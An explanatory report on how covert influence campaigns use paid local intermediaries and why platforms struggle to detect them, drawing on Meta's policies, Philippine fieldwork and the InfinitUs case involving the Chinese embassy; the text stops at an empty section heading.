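# Detecting covert influence campaigns run through paid local intermediaries

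## What the terms mean and why local intermediaries matter

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape public opinion that hides who is behind it. Governments, political parties and commercial clients have all run such operations on social media, using different kinds of people to do the posting. Suppose a government employs a man in one country to open a Facebook account under an invented name, with a stranger's photograph and a home town in another country, and to argue about that country's election. The same government hires a marketing firm, which pays a woman who really lives in that town a monthly fee to post the same arguments from the account she has used under her own name for ten years.

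A paid local intermediary is a person or firm in the target country that carries out a campaign for a client it does not disclose. The intermediary may not know who the client is. Platforms can catch a foreign operator posing as a local because he logs in from the wrong country, may make grammatical mistakes, and uses a new account with someone else's photo. These signs don't help detect a local woman who is paid to post under her own name. If she had written the same words unprompted, they would be organic speech, meaning posts that people make on their own initiative, without hidden payment or direction. They are not organic speech because she was paid a fee that her readers cannot see.

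### How the definitions arose

Much of the vocabulary comes from Facebook (Meta since 2021). Its white paper *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017), published after the 2016 US presidential election, defined information or influence operations as actions by governments or organised non-state actors to distort political sentiment at home or abroad, usually for a strategic or geopolitical end. The paper called networks of fake accounts "false amplifiers". It also set out a rule, which the company still follows, that investigators assess an account's authenticity and behaviour rather than what it publishes.

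The phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (CIB) came into use the next year. In *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (2018), dated 31 July, Meta announced that it had taken down 32 Pages and accounts because it did not want people or organisations to build networks of accounts that mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018) gave almost the same definition that October in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*, but added that most inauthentic activity on the platform was commercially motivated spam. In December, Gleicher (2018), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, recorded a short video explaining to the public what the term meant and how it differed from "fake news".

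The reason for judging behaviour rather than content is practical. Gleicher (2019) wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what these campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political talk if real supporters had shared it. The update makes the use of fake accounts the core of the offence and applies the rule to foreign and domestic actors, state and non-state, but reserves the harshest penalties for foreign actors and governments.

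Meta has since changed the wording several times. Its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, reserves the term CIB for sophisticated deception in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Earlier versions used "fake accounts" or "inauthentic accounts" instead of "false identities", and one also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) defines CIB more briefly as networks of Meta assets (accounts, Pages, Groups) that work together to mislead people using false identities, whatever they post and whether they are foreign or domestic.

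An older version of Meta's policy described foreign interference as CIB conducted on behalf of a foreign actor. The current version calls interference foreign when the operators do not live in the same country as their audience. Read literally, this makes a campaign that residents run against their own compatriots domestic, no matter who pays for it. Meta names foreign clients when it suspects them, but its country labels can still mislead. For example, it describes one network that it removed in 2026 as originating in France and Spain, but the same summary links the network to freelancers who were probably working for Russians. Meta counts 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China since it began reporting. If those totals follow the same convention, they undercount networks run for the countries that outsource most.

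Scholars dispute whether "inauthentic" is the right test. Daniel Thiele and colleagues, in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, argue that the term confuses false identity with intent to manipulate, and they would define these campaigns by intent. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, object instead that Meta has narrowed the term so much that most of the coordinated boosting it once covered can stay on the platform.

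### Three separate questions

A suspicious group of accounts raises three separate questions: whether the accounts are coordinated, whether their identities are false, and whether a foreign client is directing them. Press coverage and some research assume that if the answer to one is yes, the answer to all three is yes, and the cases below show why that assumption is wrong.

| Case | Coordinated? | False identities? | Foreign direction? |
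|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-rights supporters flood a company's page on instructions from a mailing list | Yes | No | No |
| One person runs a single fake account | No | Yes | No |
| A foreign client pays a resident to post, alone, under her own name | No | No | Yes |
| One person in Poland runs dozens of fake partisan accounts | Yes | Yes | No |
| A foreign state's employees run a network of invented locals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

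Rogers and Righetti cite the mailing-list tactic from earlier work on animal-rights campaigners. The lone fake account is an example from *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), which treats coordination, inauthenticity and harmfulness as independent of one another. The Polish network is a real case from Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). Meta traced 55 Facebook accounts, 36 Pages and 23 Groups to an individual in Poland who had built both left-wing and right-wing personas to post inside groups of each persuasion.

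Coordination, false identity and foreign direction each require different evidence. Coordination leaves traces in public posts, such as the same link appearing on many Pages within seconds. Rogers and Righetti searched Facebook for this pattern and found it in nearly the same form in an influence operation and in media groups sharing their own news stories. They could not tell authentic from inauthentic coordination until they looked at who the actors were. Evidence of false identity is mainly in records that only the platform holds. Evidence of foreign direction, meaning payment or instruction by a foreign state or its agent, is in contracts, bank transfers and private chats, much of which never passes through the platform.

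The platforms have known from the start that it is hard to establish who is behind a campaign. On the day Facebook removed those first 32 Pages and accounts, its chief security officer, Alex Stamos, explained in a post that the company was acting without naming a responsible group or country (Facebook, 2018). Outside researchers have less evidence to work with. Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026), an account of work at Thiele's research centre in Berlin, mentions coordinated link-sharing in support of the German far-right party AfD whose organisers the researchers could not identify. Even a government body with intelligence partners can attribute only some incidents. The EEAS (2026), the European Union's diplomatic service, recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and attributed 35% of them to Russia or China. It notes that both states outsource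 work through opaque networks, which preserves deniability and complicates attribution.

### Four kinds of local participant

Outsourcing to people in the target country takes several forms, and what an investigator loses depends on the form.

The local intermediary most like the familiar troll farm is a marketing or public relations firm whose staff run fake personas for a client. The identities are false, so Meta's definition applies. The other clues disappear, because staff log in from the right country, write like native speakers and keep up with local political disputes. In 2017 Weedon and colleagues noted that many fake accounts did things that required language skills and a basic knowledge of local politics. Local firms already employ people with these skills, whom a foreign government would have to find or train. Newly created accounts can still make the operation easier to detect,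 though a client can avoid this by buying accounts. Some of the fake profiles in the French and Spanish network appear to have come from account farms, which produce accounts for sale.

Influencers who know they are paid need no invented persona, because they already have a real identity, a history and followers. They may not know who is paying, since an agency can conceal the client. Checks of location, language, account age and identity find nothing suspicious. The remaining signs are the undisclosed fee and perhaps an abrupt change of subject, and it is hard to tell from outside whether an influencer was paid to express a new opinion or changed her mind. News outlets can also be paid intermediaries. During a campaign in sub-Saharan Africa, Meta found established, authentic media Pages that sold advertising to anyone who messaged them, and some had carried the operation's material.

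That campaign relied mostly on people hired under false pretences, who believed they had an ordinary job. Freelance social media managers in Mali, Nigeria, South Africa and several other countries, some with profiles on the freelance marketplace Upwork, ran Pages that posed as local news outlets and promoted Russian interests. Meta removed 67 Facebook accounts and 70 Pages, which about 621,400 accounts followed, and reported that the network had spent around $107,300 on advertising. In most cases, Meta had no evidence that the freelancers knew of any Russian backing. In a second, smaller campaign, a freelancer in Cameroon with a digital communications agency ran two supposedly independent news brands, probably for employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT. Meta thought it possible that this freelancer knew of the Russian backing.

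Meta says that platforms most often catch an operation when it acquires and disguises accounts, and that hiring a local passes this work to someone who has nothing to disguise. The client also gets mature accounts and local knowledge along with the labour. When Meta removed one manager, the client soon found another. Meta had grounds to remove the freelancers because they evaded its checks on political advertising and, after the first removals, returned with fake accounts. Someone who had only posted her own paid opinions under her real name would have given Meta neither ground, since its definition does not cover real people using their real names.

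An unpaid sympathiser posts what she believes, and the operation's accounts pick up her posts and spread them. *Who's in the Gang?* (2020), a paper on finding coordinated groups, borrows the phrase "unwitting agents" for ordinary users whom state operations draw in as "sincere activists". Weedon and colleagues described a slower version, in which operators first fill a group with fake accounts and the group sustains itself once real people have joined. The sympathiser's account is genuine and her posts are organic, so the operation can be detected only through the accounts that amplify her. Meta's policy allows the company to remove the operators and leave in place the authentic communities they had targeted or co-opted.

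The sympathiser and the deceived freelancer are both unwitting participants, people who work for or amplify an operation without knowing it is one. But the freelancer has a client, invoices and a chat history containing instructions, and an investigator who obtains those records can show that someone else commissioned the work. The sympathiser has no such records, so a method that flags her is flagging a citizen for her opinions.

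### Measuring how often a method is wrong

Some flagged accounts will belong to people like her, so a detection method's accuracy matters as much as its reach. Researchers describe accuracy with a few standard measures, which a small example can illustrate.

If 20 of 1,000 examined accounts belong to an operation, the base rate, which is the share of examined accounts that belong to it, is 2%. If a method flags 25 accounts and 15 of them belong to the operation, its precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of the operation's accounts that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The method also flags 10 of the 980 genuine accounts, so its false positive rate is about 1%.

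The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. It is twice their product divided by their sum, here 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. Researchers prefer it to a plain average because a poor method can still get a moderate score on a plain average. For example, a method that flagged all 1,000 accounts would have perfect recall but a precision of 2%, giving it a plain average of 0.51 and an F1 score of 0.04.

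In the example, the 1% and 40% figures describe the same ten mistakes. The 1% is the chance that the method flags a given genuine account, and the 40% is the chance that a flagged account is genuine. Companies and researchers can truthfully quote either figure, and the gap between them grows as the operation's accounts become rarer. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a real example from content moderation in general. Meta estimates that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake, and that mistaken removals made up less than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content people produced.

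All of these measures require a list of the accounts that belong to the operation, and that list usually comes from a platform. The Weizenbaum Institute researchers, who reviewed 62 papers, point out that most studies identifying campaigns rely on datasets released by Twitter (now X), and that nobody can analyse a campaign that nobody has detected. Published recall figures therefore show how well a method finds the kind of operation that platforms already catch. A method could find every fake persona on such a list and still miss the woman with the ten-year-old account.

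## How disinformation for hire works in the Philippines

In the Philippines, clients can hire a local intermediary, or a team to impersonate dozens of local people, through a market that the country's own politicians built. Philippine parties are weak and candidates compete mainly on personal image, so campaigns have long relied on advertising people and on journalists who take money for favourable stories. The country also has a large workforce trained in outsourced digital work, much of it overqualified for the jobs available. *Politics and Profit in the Fake News Factory* (Ong and Cabañes, 2019) names these two conditions, along with voters' resentment of a political elite, as the reasons the country became a testing ground for covert online campaigning.

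### A hierarchy of part-time workers

Much of what outsiders know about the inside of this market comes from fieldwork that the two scholars did between December 2016 and December 2017. They found professionals running campaigns for local politicians. They found no evidence of the "digital sweatshops" they had set out to find, in which Filipinos did political piecework, perhaps for clients overseas.

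Ong and Cabañes interviewed 20 people: six strategists, five anonymous influencers and nine operators of fake accounts. They began with personal contacts in advertising who had worked on the May 2016 elections, and asked each to introduce others. They also followed more than 20 public Facebook groups, Facebook pages and Twitter accounts, some for and some against Rodrigo Duterte, who won the presidency that year. A few operators handed over the passwords to their fake accounts, which let the researchers compare what people told them with what the accounts had posted.

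The strategists at the top have day jobs as account or creative directors, usually in small local agencies, because some multinational agencies forbid political work. A politician hires a strategist as a consultant to write the plan, manage the budget and recruit everyone else.

Below her are anonymous influencers, who run pages of jokes, inspirational quotations or celebrity news with 50,000 to two million followers. They sell space on these pages to brands, film studios and occasionally politicians, without telling their followers. Most also have ordinary jobs, such as programming or marketing.

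The lowest-ranking workers, who run the fake accounts, are recent graduates, freelancers and politicians' office staff, many of them outside Manila. They post a set number of comments a day in places such as a town's Facebook group. Their job is to make a candidate look popular so that real supporters feel confident enough to join in.

Ong and Cabañes describe four ways this work is organized, not all of them run by agencies. The one they met most often was inside politicians' own offices, where a chief of staff makes junior employees run fake accounts, often for no extra pay. One new graduate working for a mayoral candidate had gathered only 20 Facebook friends for her fake persona while her colleagues' accounts attracted 500, and the researchers suspected her of sabotaging it. In the second arrangement, advertising and PR consultants take on political projects for a fee. In the third, website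 owners publish sensational stories for advertising revenue and later pick up political partners. The fourth is state propaganda, which they describe from journalists' reports. A foreign client could not easily use a politician's office staff, but the consultants already work for whoever commissions a project.

None of the 20 interviewees called themselves a troll. Strategists described the work as a game or a television drama, and one compared herself to the political fixer in the American series *Scandal*. Influencers said they did the same thing for brands, or for free when a Filipina competed in Miss Universe. Operators talked about money, or about a boss they could not refuse. When the researchers asked who was responsible for fake news, people at each level blamed someone else, often "real" supporters. Because interviewees excused their work and shifted blame, a strategist's claim that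 she deals only in half-truths is weaker evidence than the posting history of an account whose password the researchers held.

### From client brief to trending hashtag

Together, the interviews describe the usual sequence of a campaign, though they don't follow any single one from beginning to end. A client comes to a strategist with a problem, such as an election, a scandal or a bill he wants passed. The strategist turns it into objectives, sometimes with little help from the client. One recalled a veteran presidential candidate who left that part entirely to her. The strategist then writes a few core messages, chooses the platforms and draws up a schedule. The resulting plan is much like one a telecoms company would receive for the launch of a new tariff.

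The deception begins when the strategist creates fake personas to deliver the message. For each one, she writes a "brand bible", a manual that sets out the character's background, personality, daily routine and politics, so that several operators can share one account. One strategist's most successful character was an attractive, well-educated young woman with a bikini photograph. An operator on another shift broke character by posting a holiday picture with a caption in bad English.

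The strategist picks influencers whose existing pages have a tone that suits the job, such as an angry page for an attack, and gives them a hashtag and a time to post. One influencer, a digital marketer with a computer engineering degree, described recruiting ten others to post together at the agreed hour, each in their own style. The influencer avoided obvious branding because followers leave a page once they think someone is paying it. Concealing the payment is also deceptive, but these influencers were already hiding payments they received from commercial brands.

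The fake accounts then like, share and comment. If an opponent's hashtag is gaining popularity, the strategist can have influencers post misspelled versions, which splits the post count and keeps the original off the trending list.

The last step is measuring engagement. Influencers who bring in the most likes and retweets earn higher rates, as they would from a brand, although some of that engagement may come from the campaign's own fake accounts. One strategist won clients by telling them to go online at six in the evening and watch her make a hashtag trend.

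Once operators, influencers and sincere supporters are all posting the same hashtag, even researchers have trouble separating them. In 2016 Ong and Cabañes followed #IlibingNa ("bury him now"), a campaign to give the former dictator Ferdinand Marcos a hero's burial. They reported that its hashtags, memes and attacks on critics closely resembled the sequence their interviewees had described. *From Disinformation to Influence Operations* (Fallorina, Lanuza and colleagues, 2023), an account of three Philippine elections that Ong co-wrote, cites the same hashtag as an example of inorganic engagement that such strategists organised. The original observation does not establish this, because the Marcos family had many sincere admirers and a resemblance does not show that anyone paid for the campaign.

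### Pay without paperwork

The best price data come from the 2022 election, which Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the dictator's son, won. *Political Economy of Covert Influence Operations in the 2022 Philippine Elections* (Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 21 people, of whom 11 were influencers and the rest were campaign staff, consultants and one leader of a small troll team. The table lists the rates the interviewees reported, at about 55 pesos to the dollar, and includes the unpaid office staff from the earlier fieldwork for comparison.

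| Work | Reported pay or offer |
|---|---|
| Junior staff running fake accounts for a politician | Often nothing beyond their salary |
| Leading a team that made attack videos and memes | P20,000 a month, for 40 pieces |
| One TikTok post | P5,000 to P30,000 |
| Campaign content, offered to one influencer who refused | P25,000 at the start of the election period, P250,000 two months before the vote |
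| A well-known influencer switching from attacking a politician to praising him | P500,000 a month, plus luxury vehicles |
| One short video by an influencer in high demand | P3 million |

These figures come from people's recollections, and the highest ones are based on very few accounts. Only 16% of those invited were willing to take part. Some agreed but withdrew after reading the consent form, and others sent hostile emails. Many of the influencers interviewed described themselves as volunteers, so much of the evidence about paid influencers comes from the consultants who hired them or from rivals in other camps.

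The interviewees agreed that almost nobody signs a contract. A campaign can look at an influencer's page to check that she has delivered, and exposure would hurt both sides. One consultant said the only written trace of an arrangement was a Viber group chat. One interviewee settled terms with a famous influencer on a Ferris wheel at a shopping mall. Smaller influencers often start on trial, and the campaign keeps those whose posts catch on.

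Go-betweens help hide the client. In one troll team, the creatives worked separately and knew only their leader, who knew one intermediary. Only the intermediary dealt with the financier, and he or she also took charge of posting the finished videos. *Influence operations as brokerage*, by Gaw and colleagues, draws on 22 interviews with people who led or staffed operations in 2022. It describes covert campaign firms as modern political brokers between clients, platforms and voters. Under this arrangement, workers can easily take part without knowing who the client is. One influencer received a large offer to promote a politician he already liked, but could not tell who was paying. He turned it down after the camp refused to pay more.

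Some civil society groups also paid influencers to popularise fact-checks, on the understanding that the payment would stay undisclosed. Even a perfect detector of secret payments would therefore flag this work as well as propaganda.

### From famous bloggers to small accounts

In 2016 the most visible people in this business were celebrities. Mocha Uson, an entertainer with millions of Facebook followers, campaigned for Duterte and later received a series of government posts. Fallorina and colleagues found that by the 2019 midterm elections, campaigns had moved towards micro-influencers (10,000 to 50,000 followers) and nano-influencers (1,000 to 9,999). The campaigns also used closed Facebook groups, where journalists and fact-checkers see less.

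The paper presents the shift to small accounts as a response to tighter policing by the platforms, at a time when Facebook was removing networks of Philippine pages and accounts. That is plausible, but small accounts also made marketing sense because their followers know and trust them and they get more engagement for their size. Campaigns might have made the same move even without tighter policing.

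In 2022 the range of participants widened again. Academics and partisan vloggers lent politicians an air of expertise, a sitting senator attacked the opposition in professionally made comedy sketches, and young supporters filled TikTok with flattering clips. Gaw and colleagues found that the newer influencers made fewer plainly false claims and used more coded language that recalled older falsehoods, which left moderators little to remove.

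Campaigns kept using fake accounts when they added real influencers. *Nexus of Manipulation*, a 2024 playbook from the international media-support organisation Internews, records that Twitter suspended hundreds of accounts promoting Marcos in January 2022, and that by a week after the May vote Meta had removed 15,000 accounts for inauthentic behaviour. It also describes a common domestic pattern in which a partisan vlogger posts a video on YouTube, obscure websites embed it, and Facebook accounts spread the links. Some operators make their websites look like news outlets.

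Internews contrasts this with foreign operations, which typically start with a story in state media that friendly experts repeat before it floods other platforms. The contrast helps when a foreign state uses its own outlets, but if the state pays a Filipino vlogger, the result will look like the domestic pattern. To identify foreign operations, the playbook recommends looking for links to foreign states, citizens and interests. A hired Filipino is not a foreign citizen, and many Filipinos hold opinions that happen to suit Beijing or Washington, so only a link to a state would show that an operation is foreign. The playbook's own position also matters, because the US government funded it and Chinese state media had attacked the project.

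### Counting the influencers and the money

The team that collected the prices also tried to measure the shift to real people. In *Covert political campaigning*, the journal version of their study, Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues (2025) started with 44,530 influencer accounts that had discussed the election on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or TikTok. They left out news organisations, politicians and institutions.

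The researchers scored every account on 18 indicators in three groups. Network indicators measured an account's position among other accounts and the strength of its ties. Behavioural indicators included sharing the same link at the same time as other accounts, and content indicators included partisanship and attacks on the media. They weighted the three groups equally and flagged accounts whose scores were abnormally high for their platform.

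That gave 1,425 accounts, about 3% of the total. In the 2023 count, 587 were on YouTube, 544 on TikTok, 207 on Facebook and 87 on Twitter, and they may have belonged to as few as 584 people. Strong partisanship stood out on all four platforms. Signs of false identity, such as pseudonyms or names that imitate news outlets, were mostly absent.

The result fits the interviews, in which campaigns sought out real people with their own followings. It also exposes a weakness in the method, because without false identity the remaining signs are intense partisanship, heavy posting and close ties to like-minded accounts, all of which committed volunteers share. The researchers had no list of accounts known to be paid, so nobody can calculate the method's precision or recall. A rule that flags extreme scores will also find some accounts in almost any large, uneven population, even if nobody in it was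 paid. The team accepts that some of the 1,425 may have been independent.

The study also excluded the smallest participants, because it required at least 10,000 followers on every platform except YouTube, where the minimum was 1,000. Since it left out nano-influencers on Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, it cannot show whether the shift towards them continued after 2019.

Gaw and colleagues estimated the cost from this list by multiplying each account's election posts between October 2021 and May 2022 by a price per post. The price was based on the commercial rates of about 300 influencers and rose with the number of followers. Rates differ between platforms, so the team applied the lowest, TikTok's, to all four. The total was about P1.5 billion ($27 million), including P939 million for Facebook.

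A rough check suggests this is too high. The average flagged Facebook account had 252 posts at an average price of P14,752, which comes to P3.7 million over about seven months. The famous influencer who switched sides for P500,000 a month would have earned P3.5 million in the same time, not counting the vehicles. The average flagged account is unlikely to have earned that much.

The lower estimate of P600 million, or about $11 million, deals with part of the problem by assuming that the most expensive quarter of accounts worked for a fixed fee, set at the level where the top quarter begins. The team calls this a what-if scenario because it learned from interviews that such retainers exist, but not how many people had them. Both totals also put a price on unpaid work, on the reasoning that volunteers contributed something of value. They estimate what the campaigning would have cost at market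 rates rather than what candidates paid.

That distinction is sometimes lost. *The power and cost of socmed influencers in the 2022 elections*, a report by the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files, gives the upper figure as money that candidates spent outside their declared expenses. The study's breakdown by candidate can be read the same way. It assigns P351 million to Marcos and P135 million to his main rival, Leni Robredo, based only on whom each influencer supported.

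Marcos declared P623 million for his whole campaign. Even a fraction of the estimated spending on influencers would be large compared with the official campaign accounts, which show none of it. Before the 2022 vote, the election commission began requiring candidates to report contracted "social media associates", but Gaw and colleagues found that no candidate had complied.

### Labour and law rather than bots

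The strategists in the first round of fieldwork saw little value in bots, which are accounts run by software. One called them "stupid and obvious and easily killed". A campaign needed people who knew the current jokes and slang and could sense what voters were angry about.

Ong and Cabañes therefore look for the causes in working conditions and weak regulation. Educated people in insecure jobs take political projects as a sideline, and short contracts make it easy to disown the result. One influencer had turned to digital marketing after computer engineering employers repeatedly rejected her, which she attributed to being transgender. Agencies treat political consulting as an open secret. When the two researchers wrote, the advertising industry's self-regulator reviewed advertisements but not paid influencers, and election law required candidates to declare spending on television and radio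 but not online.

They therefore conclude that exposing individual trolls subjects them to harassment but leaves the strategist in business, able to replace them within days. They would prefer agencies to disclose their political clients, campaign finance law to cover online work, and young creative workers to have better conditions.

The case against bots is weaker than the rest of the argument. Strategists sell human wit, so they have a reason to disparage automation, and the fieldwork did not measure how much automation was in use. The labour explanation also fits lower-ranked workers better than strategists, who, by the researchers' account, already have good careers and want influence in a new industry. More secure employment would not obviously deter them. The evidence on regulation is firmer, though the 2022 election showed that a disclosure rule achieves little if candidates can ignore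 it.

It is harder to say how far this applies to foreign clients, because the people researchers interviewed described mostly Philippine politicians. Ong and Cabañes warned in 2019 that the industry was preparing to sell its services abroad, but they based this on press reports. The interviews don't rule out that foreign money was already involved. The leader of the troll team in 2022 recalled his recruiter saying that the money came from someone outside any party who wanted to stir things up. He never found out who the person was or whether they were Filipino.

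## Foreign clients in the Philippine market

In May 2025, the chief executive of InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, a Chinese-owned public relations firm in Makati, Metro Manila, told the Philippine Senate that the firm had worked for the Chinese embassy. The nature of that work is still disputed. Senator Francis Tolentino and several news organisations say the embassy paid for fake Filipino personas that argued China's case on Facebook. The firm says it organised events and did ordinary publicity work.

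### The contract and the cheque

Tolentino made the accusation on 24 April 2025, less than three weeks before the midterm elections, at a hearing of a Senate committee he chaired. He presented a service agreement between the embassy and InfinitUs, dated August 2023. According to ABS-CBN's *Chinese Embassy hired troll farm to spread disinformation*, the agreement made the firm the embassy's agency for handling "issues" on social media and gave "dedicated keyboard warriors" a vital part in the work. He also showed a copy of a cheque for P930,000 (about $16,800) from the embassy to InfinitUs, dated 11 September 2023.

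Senator Tolentino also alleged that the firm had created 330 fake accounts on Facebook and X, according to Manila Bulletin's *'Keyboard warriors' for hire?* (2025). He said the accounts impersonated teachers and overseas workers, among others, and that the firm boasted of having drawn in about 50,000 people. Tolentino had reasons of his own to present the operation as large, since he was running for re-election and, according to a National Security Council official who spoke to reporters after the hearing, was himself a target of smears.

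InfinitUs replied the next day. In a statement that GMA News quoted in *InfinitUs denies contract with Chinese Embassy to ‘hire trolls’*, the firm called the agreement "unsigned" and "at best, a forgery". It accepted that the cheque was real but described it as lawful payment for legitimate services.

At a second hearing in May, chief executive Paul Li testified that "we are the PR company for the Chinese Embassy" and said the cheque had paid for an event in June 2023. Tolentino responded with the firm's sales order for the same sum. Philippine Daily Inquirer's *PR firm helping Chinese Embassy may face treason, senator warns* reports that InfinitUs used the order to request money for masks, face shields and COVID-19 tests for the event, three months after it took place. The order makes Li's explanation look odd, but it doesn't show that the money went on fake accounts. Li denied running the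 330 accounts, and the embassy also rejected the accusation, as Robles reported in *Calls for sanctions as Philippine probe accuses Chinese embassy of influence campaign*.

In December 2025, Don Kevin Hapal of the Philippine news site Rappler published an investigation based on the firm's instructions for new staff. The instructions describe a team of 11 people running 300 Facebook accounts and 30 X accounts, which matches Tolentino's total. Each person had to produce 700 to 1,000 comments and shares a month. If all 11 met the target, each account acted about once a day, which is normal for a real Facebook user. These are the firm's own figures for what it planned or claimed to run, and nobody outside the firm has published a list of 330 accounts. Introvigne, in *Philippines*, quotes the marketing director's reply to the investigation, another flat denial.

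*Rewriting reality* (2025), a review of the year's influence campaigns by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ), put the price at P3.7 million. That is only slightly more than one sought-after influencer's fee for a single video in 2022. Four cheques of P930,000 would come to P3.72 million, so the one Tolentino displayed could have been a quarterly instalment. That would support his account of the cheque over Li's, but the match between the sums is only circumstantial evidence.

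### From progress reports to posts

The strongest evidence that the fake accounts existed comes from journalists. Reuters' *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines* (October 2025) draws on the August 2023 contract in which the Chinese embassy hired InfinitUs for "guiding public opinion" on Facebook and X, the firm's progress reports to the embassy, and interviews with two former employees and two Philippine officials.

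One undated report by the firm was especially useful because it recorded comments that the firm's profiles had left on the embassy's pages. The reporters looked up the names and identified at least ten Facebook accounts that belonged to what the firm called its "army". Outsiders have therefore confirmed about 3% of the number Tolentino alleged. Reuters presented ten as a minimum, so this count doesn't refute the larger figure.

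One of the ten profiles was a young man called "Vince Dimaano". In November 2021, the Chinese ambassador asked Filipinos on Facebook to name their favourite things about China. "Vince" was among hundreds of admirers who replied, and he did so three times. He defended the Chinese coast guard, praised the Chinese vaccine Sinovac, shared negative articles about Western vaccines and urged Filipinos to stop fighting China over the sea. InfinitUs had put him and several other profiles online in the autumn of 2020, almost three years before the date on the 2023 contract, so that agreement can't have started the work. The published documents don't show what terms covered the earlier years.

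Reuters also compared the claims in the firm's reports with what happened on a politician's page. In November 2024 the Philippines passed laws to strengthen its maritime claims, and Congressman Robert Ace Barbers was one of their main advocates. InfinitUs told the embassy that it had run an "aggressive comment campaign" on his Facebook posts that month. Barbers normally received a few dozen comments per post, but in late November he received hundreds, including accusations of crimes made without evidence.

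The timing fits, but the evidence linking the firm to particular comments is weaker. Reuters found no sample comments in the firm's report. One line that Rappler found in the firm's script accuses Barbers of backing baseless laws and doesn't mention crime. Some of the abuse could have come from Filipinos who disliked him, or from another campaign. A firm that sells attacks also has a commercial reason to take credit for a surge that others helped to cause. The report is good evidence that InfinitUs told its client it had attacked a sitting legislator, but weaker evidence of how much of the attack it carried out.

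Two former employees told Reuters that InfinitUs also created Ni Hao Manila ("Hello, Manila"), a news and culture brand made to look as though Filipinos ran it. It posted videos that praised China's navy and criticised Philippine security cooperation with the United States, and the fake profiles shared some of them. The outlet had about 115,000 followers on YouTube and 300,000 on TikTok, but one of the former employees said the firm had bought likes and follows for it. TikTok investigated after Reuters contacted it and removed fake followers, so the totals overstate the real audience by an unknown amount.

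### Writers and award winners

The fake profiles also spread anti-American work by real Filipino writers, some of whom had received money from Beijing. The payments Reuters itemised were awards from the Association for Philippines-China Understanding (APCU), a friendship organisation that former president Gloria Arroyo and a Chinese Communist Party agency had re-established. APCU has honoured dozens of prominent Filipinos since 2021. It told Reuters that the Chinese embassy funded the awards and that several included cash, roughly $850 to $3,440 each.

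The recipients who responded denied making any deal. Manuel Mamba, a provincial leader who had opposed some plans to host US troops, said he had accepted a plaque and knew of no money. APCU put the value of his award at $2,570. Regina Tecson, an aide to Vice President Sara Duterte, said her award of about $1,700 carried no conditions and that she had spent it on charity. In a 2024 internal presentation that Reuters saw, a Philippine security agency had named four other recipients, three of them writers, as instruments of Chinese influence.

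The China friendship group's awards were always public. In June 2026 Manila Bulletin's *APCU honors champions of PH-China understanding* (2026) covered that year's ceremony at the Manila Hotel, which the Chinese ambassador attended, and ran a photograph of the three winners, including a former national security adviser. The cash was harder to discover, and one recipient says he did not know about it.

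Measured by Meta's false-identity test, the people and accounts in this case range from wholly invented to wholly genuine.

| Participant | Identity shown to readers | What was harder to see | Does Meta's test reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vince Dimaano" and the other invented Filipinos | False | The firm and the embassy | Clearly. Meta removed the profiles |
| Ni Hao Manila | Apparently Filipino-run | InfinitUs, which had created it | Partly. It misled people about who ran it, but proving that requires evidence of ownership |
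| Filipino writers who had received money from Beijing | Real | The money | Hardly. The test covers the fake accounts that spread their work |
| Public figures with cash awards, who deny any exchange | Real | The cash, though the ceremony was public | Hardly. They used no false identity |

Whether the last two groups belong in the same case as "Vince" depends on what counts as foreign direction. If any payment from a foreign state counts, they qualify, because the embassy's money reached them. But an award can reward opinions that a writer already held. To show direction in a stricter sense, an investigator would need evidence that the money, or the prospect of it, changed what someone wrote. Reuters published no such evidence for any recipient. The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the investigation by saying that Beijing does not interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

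### How the case came to light

Leaked company papers, rather than analysis of Facebook posts, exposed InfinitUs. These led to profiles, and former employees then provided details missing from the papers. After Reuters alerted Meta to the accounts, Meta confirmed that they broke its rules and removed them, but did not comment on the campaign. Some of the accounts had been online for about five years by then.

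The firm had not disguised the accounts well. One profile picture was a stock photo that Dreamstime sold as an image of a "handsome Asian man". "Vince" and two other accounts in the set had posted nearly identical business reviews, which an investigator at the analysis company Graphika identified as a sign of inauthentic behaviour. She also noticed that some Ni Hao Manila videos on TikTok had hundreds of likes but no comments.

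A platform could have seen all of this earlier. A stock photo is weak evidence by itself, because plenty of real people use someone else's picture. Near-identical reviews are much stronger evidence, since three strangers rarely describe a shop in the same words, and a company with access to every review can search for duplicates. But the results of such a search would have looked like the work of a marketing firm selling fake reviews. The profiles' enthusiasm for the ambassador's page was weak evidence of a political client, because hundreds of other accounts were praising China on the same page, and the page's sincere followers would do the same.

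Location would have helped even less, because InfinitUs was in Makati. By contrast, Facebook said that a network of pro-Duterte accounts it took down in 2020 originated in China. Only the contract, the cheque and the reports connected "Vince" to the embassy.

The paperwork did not lead to an obvious legal remedy either. InfinitUs's website and Facebook page went offline the weekend after the first hearing, according to Manila Bulletin's *Senate may summon PR firm behind pro-China troll farms*, and diplomatic immunity kept the senators from summoning the ambassador. Tolentino spoke of charging the firm's Filipino executives with treason. But in October 2026 the Department of Justice told senators that the Philippines still had no law specifically defining and punishing foreign interference, as Murcia (2026) reported in *DOJ*.

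### The American campaign against Chinese vaccines

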